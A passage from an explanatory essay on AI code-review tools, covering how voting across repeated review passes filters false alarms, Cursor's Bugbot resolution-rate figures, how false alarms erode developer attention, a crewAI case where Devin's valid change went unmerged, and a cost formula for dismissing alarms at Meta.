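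To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose each of eight passes independently has a 2% chance of raising a particular false alarm. There is a 15% chance that at least one pass raises it, but only a 1% chance that two or more do. If each pass spots a real bug half the time, the vote keeps that bug 96% of the time. If each pass spots a subtler bug only 10% of the time, the vote keeps it 19% of the time, although at least one pass would find it 57% of the time. In practice, the passes read the same code with the same prompt, so they probably share some false alarms, which the vote can't remove.

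Kaplan says voting was one of the most effective early improvements, but the evidence was the opinion of Cursor's own engineers, and no figure separates its effect from that of the other steps. The largest gains came later, in autumn 2025, when Cursor replaced the fixed sequence of passes with a single agent that decides where to look.

Cursor tracks Bugbot's "resolution rate", the share of reported bugs that the author has fixed by the time the change is merged, as judged by a model. Between July 2025 and January 2026, this rate rose from 52% to over 70%, while the number of bugs reported per review rose from 0.4 to 0.7. By these figures, the number of reports that led to a fix more than doubled per review, while the number that didn't stayed at about one for every five reviews. The measure doesn't count bugs that Bugbot missed, and it can count a wrong report as resolved if the author acts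 on it.

Cursor profits if customers believe these numbers, and no outside group has checked them. A later announcement, *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper* (Smale, Volkov and Zhao, 2026), reports 10% more bugs found per review but gives no resolution rate, so it doesn't show how many of the extra findings were useful.

### What a false alarm costs

On a benchmark, a false alarm lowers the score by a fixed amount and doesn't affect how later alarms are counted. In a real project, an alarm only helps if someone reads it, and false alarms can lead people to stop reading. If a reviewer catches 80% of bugs but people read its comments only half the time, it stops at most 40% of the bugs. A reviewer that catches 60% and whose comments people always read can stop up to 60%.

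Cambronero and colleagues say they built their filters to prevent wasted time and lost trust, but none of the three companies has published a measurement of how quickly developers stop paying attention. Qi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which maintainers came to see bot activity as noise. Their data also suggest that people judge an agent's proposals partly by its reputation. Projects that had merged few of their earlier agent proposals accepted 33% of the new speed-ups, while those that had merged nearly all accepted 84%. Some of this gap comes from people who run agents on their own projects and merge whatever they produce. Whether a change came with a test made no detectable difference to acceptance.

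One case from the agent framework crewAI shows that a good change can go unmerged. Devin proposed deleting two lines that it said sent the same results to a model twice. An AI review appeared two minutes later, but no person approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days without activity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the deletion within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. The maintainers didn't record why they had passed over Devin's version.

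How many false alarms people will put up with also depends on how long each one takes to dismiss. If a check has precision P, a false alarm takes time T to dismiss and a caught bug saves time B, the check saves time overall when

P × B > (1 − P) × T

Meta's engineers said that dismissing an alarm took only a few minutes. If it took five minutes, at a precision of 19.5% the alarms would save time overall if catching a bug saved more than about 20 minutes on average. If every false alarm instead took an hour of test debugging, catching a bug would have to save more than four hours on average. These estimates leave out the work of building the system and of the staff who screened the alarms first, as well as any loss of trust.

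Becker and colleagues therefore designed the alarm to be quick for an engineer to answer. Soon after proposing a change, the engineer gets a short chat message with a question, such as whether an expression that used to be true should now be false. The engineer needs to open the test only if the new behavior is surprising. A question about the order of items in a large data structure can take far longer to answer, so Meta's rules rank an alarm higher if it would be quick to dismiss.
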